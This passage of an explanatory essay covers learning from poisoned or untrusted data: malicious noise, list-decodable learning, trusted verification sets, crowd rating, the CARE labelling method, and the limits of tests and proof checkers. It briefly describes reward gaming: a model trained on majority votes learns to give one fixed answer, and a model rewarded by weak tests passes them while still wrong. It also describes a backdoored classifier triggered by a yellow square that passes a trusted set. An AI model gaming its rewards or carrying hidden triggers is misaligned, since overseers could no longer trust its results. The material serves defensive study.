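The poisonous examples match in the same way, so the learner can't tell which rule is true. It also can't avoid choosing, because getting either the red or the white mushrooms wrong means an error of at least 10% on the edible or the poisonous ones. In general, the tie occurs when planted examples are as common as genuine ones of the rare kind. This means β = (1 − β)ε, which gives the formula. An attacker who controls more of the data can recreate the tie by leaving some of it unchanged.

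About 91% of the examples in this case are clean, but the attacker concentrates the errors on the mushrooms that distinguish the two rules. Angluin and Laird studied noise that affects each example's label independently, so it can't be concentrated this way. Suppose such noise flips 40% of labels, and two rules disagree about 10% of mushrooms. In 1,000 examples, the rules disagree on about 100, and the true rule should match about 60 of those labels. With enough examples, the true rule will almost certainly match more labels than the other rule. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy with random label noise at any fixed rate below 50%.

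Kearns and Li also show that when β is less than ε/4, which is below their limit, a learner with enough examples can succeed by choosing a rule that disagrees with nearly as few of them as possible. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the number of examples this strategy needs can grow with the inverse square of the distance between β and the limit, so halving that distance can require about four times as many.

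### When most of the data is bad

If only a minority of the data is good, a learner may still be able to narrow the possibilities to a short list. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, call this list-decodable learning. Suppose 250 of 1,000 measurements are genuine and cluster around an unknown true value. An attacker can use the other 750 to build three fake clusters of the same shape. The learner can't tell which cluster is genuine, but it can return all four centres and rule out everything else.

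A counting argument shows why the list can be short. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for genuine data that follow a bell curve. If a share α of the data is genuine, every plausible centre must account for at least that share, spread around the centre in a bell curve. If the plausible centres are far enough apart, at least half of each curve lies in a region where it is higher than all the others. Each region then contains at least α/2 of the data, and the regions don't overlap, so there can be at most 2/α centres, or eight when α = 0.25.

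Finding the centres efficiently is harder. Charikar and colleagues assume that the genuine points are independent draws from a distribution with limited spread in every direction, that there are at least about as many of them as there are dimensions, and that the learner knows roughly what share of the data is genuine. They assume nothing about the other points. Their algorithm has four main steps:

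1. Fit a separate estimate to every data point, with a penalty that keeps all the estimates inside a small ellipsoid. A bad point can then affect the estimates for genuine points only by stretching the ellipsoid.
2. Try to replace each point's estimate with an average of many other points' estimates. This works well for genuine points, which have many similar neighbours.
3. Give less weight to points for which the replacement fits badly, and repeat until the ellipsoid is small enough.
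4. Group the estimates into clusters, refine each cluster and return one candidate from each.

The algorithm uses coherence to reject isolated points, but it doesn't try to choose between large coherent groups. For that, Charikar and colleagues add a small trusted set of independently verified examples. They expect choosing among m candidates to require on the order of log m verified examples. If each verified example rules out half of the remaining wrong candidates, ten are enough to reduce 1,000 candidates to about one.

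For some problems the candidates are too inaccurate to be useful. With a list of about 1/α candidates, the best one can still be off by more than a standard deviation, and this error grows as α falls. Chen, Compton and colleagues prove that a longer list can bring the error down to any ε, measured in standard deviations. The list needs about

L = exp(log²(1/α) / ε²)

candidates, up to a constant in the exponent, and the trusted set needs on the order of log L / ε² examples. With α = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, and all the unknown constants set to 1, this is about 31 trusted examples in any number of dimensions. Averaging trusted examples alone would take about 4,000 in 1,000 dimensions. But the efficient algorithm also needs at least exp(L) untrusted examples, which in this case is a number with more than 900 digits. The result shows that a small trusted set can be enough in principle, but it doesn't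 provide a practical method for these settings.

### Checking a crowd

Steinhardt and colleagues apply the same idea to raters. Reliable raters rank items in roughly the same order, so they form a large group with similar ratings. If they are a share α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. A manager can therefore rate a few random items and choose the group whose ratings best match the manager's own. The manager should do this after the raters have finished, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to the manager's ratings.

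The number of items the manager has to rate doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. To find the best 10% of items with an average quality loss of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives about 1,000 ratings by the manager and, if half the raters are reliable, about 800,000 by each rater, ignoring constants and logarithms. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the bound on ratings per rater can probably be improved. They also assume that reliable raters err independently, so a misconception shared by the reliable raters could still affect the result.

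Trusted checks can also replace rewards for agreement. Peer prediction pays workers according to how their answers compare with those of other workers. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) cites an analysis of one such scheme, which found that workers earn more if they all give the same fixed answer than if they all answer truthfully. Similarly, a language model trained with a majority-vote reward can exploit it by learning to give one answer to every question. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that a scheme that relies only on occasionally comparing workers' answers with trusted reports can need fewer of those reports than one that also uses agreement between workers.

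### Asking for the most useful labels

If a learner can ask for only some of the correct labels, it should ask where they would change its training most. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, apply this to language models that train on majority votes. They first measure how much a correct label would change the training signal. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The corrective advantage gap is

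gap = √Σ(advantage from the correct label − advantage from the vote)²,

where the sum runs over the responses to a problem. Suppose, as before, that a model answers 12 five times, 10 twice and 15 once.

| Correct answer | Responses that give it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 15 | 1 | 4.9 |
| Another number | 0 | 2.8 |

The gap is largest when the majority is wrong but some responses are right, because the label then shows which responses to reinforce. If every response is wrong, a correct label only prevents the model from learning the wrong answer.

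The learner can't compute the gap without the correct label, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it. Two small classifiers use the model's activations, the lengths of its responses and the distribution of its answers. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the majority answers with the highest estimated reliability and weights them by that estimate. For the remaining problems, the second classifier predicts the gap. CARE requests labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, drops the rest, and uses the new labels to improve both classifiers.

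Wang and colleagues trained models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and allowed CARE to request labels for 20% of them. The table gives average accuracy on six other sets of problems.

| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
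| Labels for the 20% with the largest true gaps, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, 20% labelled | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between training on votes alone and training on all the correct labels. With the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling when it could request 40% of the labels.

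Labels for a random 20% of problems barely helped, probably because the wrong votes on the other problems were still in the training data. CARE even beat the method that knew the true gaps, but that method also kept all the remaining votes. When Wang and colleagues removed those votes and trained the competing methods only on labelled problems, all of them improved, though CARE still beat most. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from dropping unreliable votes.

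The 20% budget may also understate how much outside information the method used. Wang and colleagues define their goal as the performance of the best version of the model saved during training, and finding that version requires correct answers beyond that 20%.

### Running programs and checking proofs

Some answers can be checked without a person labelling each one. For example, a computer can check a program by running it on test cases with known correct outputs. These checks break the symmetry because relabelling a faulty program as correct doesn't change what it outputs.

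Tests show only how a program behaves on the inputs they include. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests. If it fails only when a list is empty and no test includes an empty list, it will pass any number of tests. A model rewarded for passing those tests could make the same mistake in every program it writes.

A proof checker verifies that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so it covers every case of the formal statement. But someone has to check that the statement means what was intended. In the proof checker Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A statement about ordinary subtraction can therefore change meaning when someone writes it in Lean with natural numbers. The checker would correctly accept a proof of the formal statement even if the original claim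 was false.

Neither method can directly check a biography or an opinion about which response is more helpful. Labels for such tasks still depend on people or documents, which can also share errors.

### When a trusted set is unrepresentative

The guarantees of Charikar and colleagues require the trusted examples to come from the same distribution as the genuine data. This is hard when some examples are easier to verify than others. An annotator building a trusted set of dog photographs might leave out the low-contrast ones because nobody can be sure what they show. A model that calls every low-contrast dog a cat would then get a perfect score on the trusted set.

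If a trusted set is representative, its size limits how common an undetected error can be. An error that affected 1% of cases would be absent from a random sample of 300 examples only about 5% of the time. If the 300 examples were all clear photographs, this calculation would apply only to clear photographs. Training on an easy task with known answers, as Canavan and colleagues did, carries a similar risk, because success on the easy task doesn't guarantee success on the hard one.

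The method of verification can also be flawed. If someone labels a mushroom safe because a volunteer who ate it felt well the next day, the trusted set may include mushrooms with a slow-acting poison. Collecting more labels this way would repeat the error.

A classifier with a backdoor can get a perfect score on a trusted set, just as it can pass an ordinary accuracy test. If it labels every image containing a yellow square as a ship, adding thousands of ordinary photographs to the trusted set wouldn't expose the backdoor, but adding a few correctly labelled photographs of other things with the square would.
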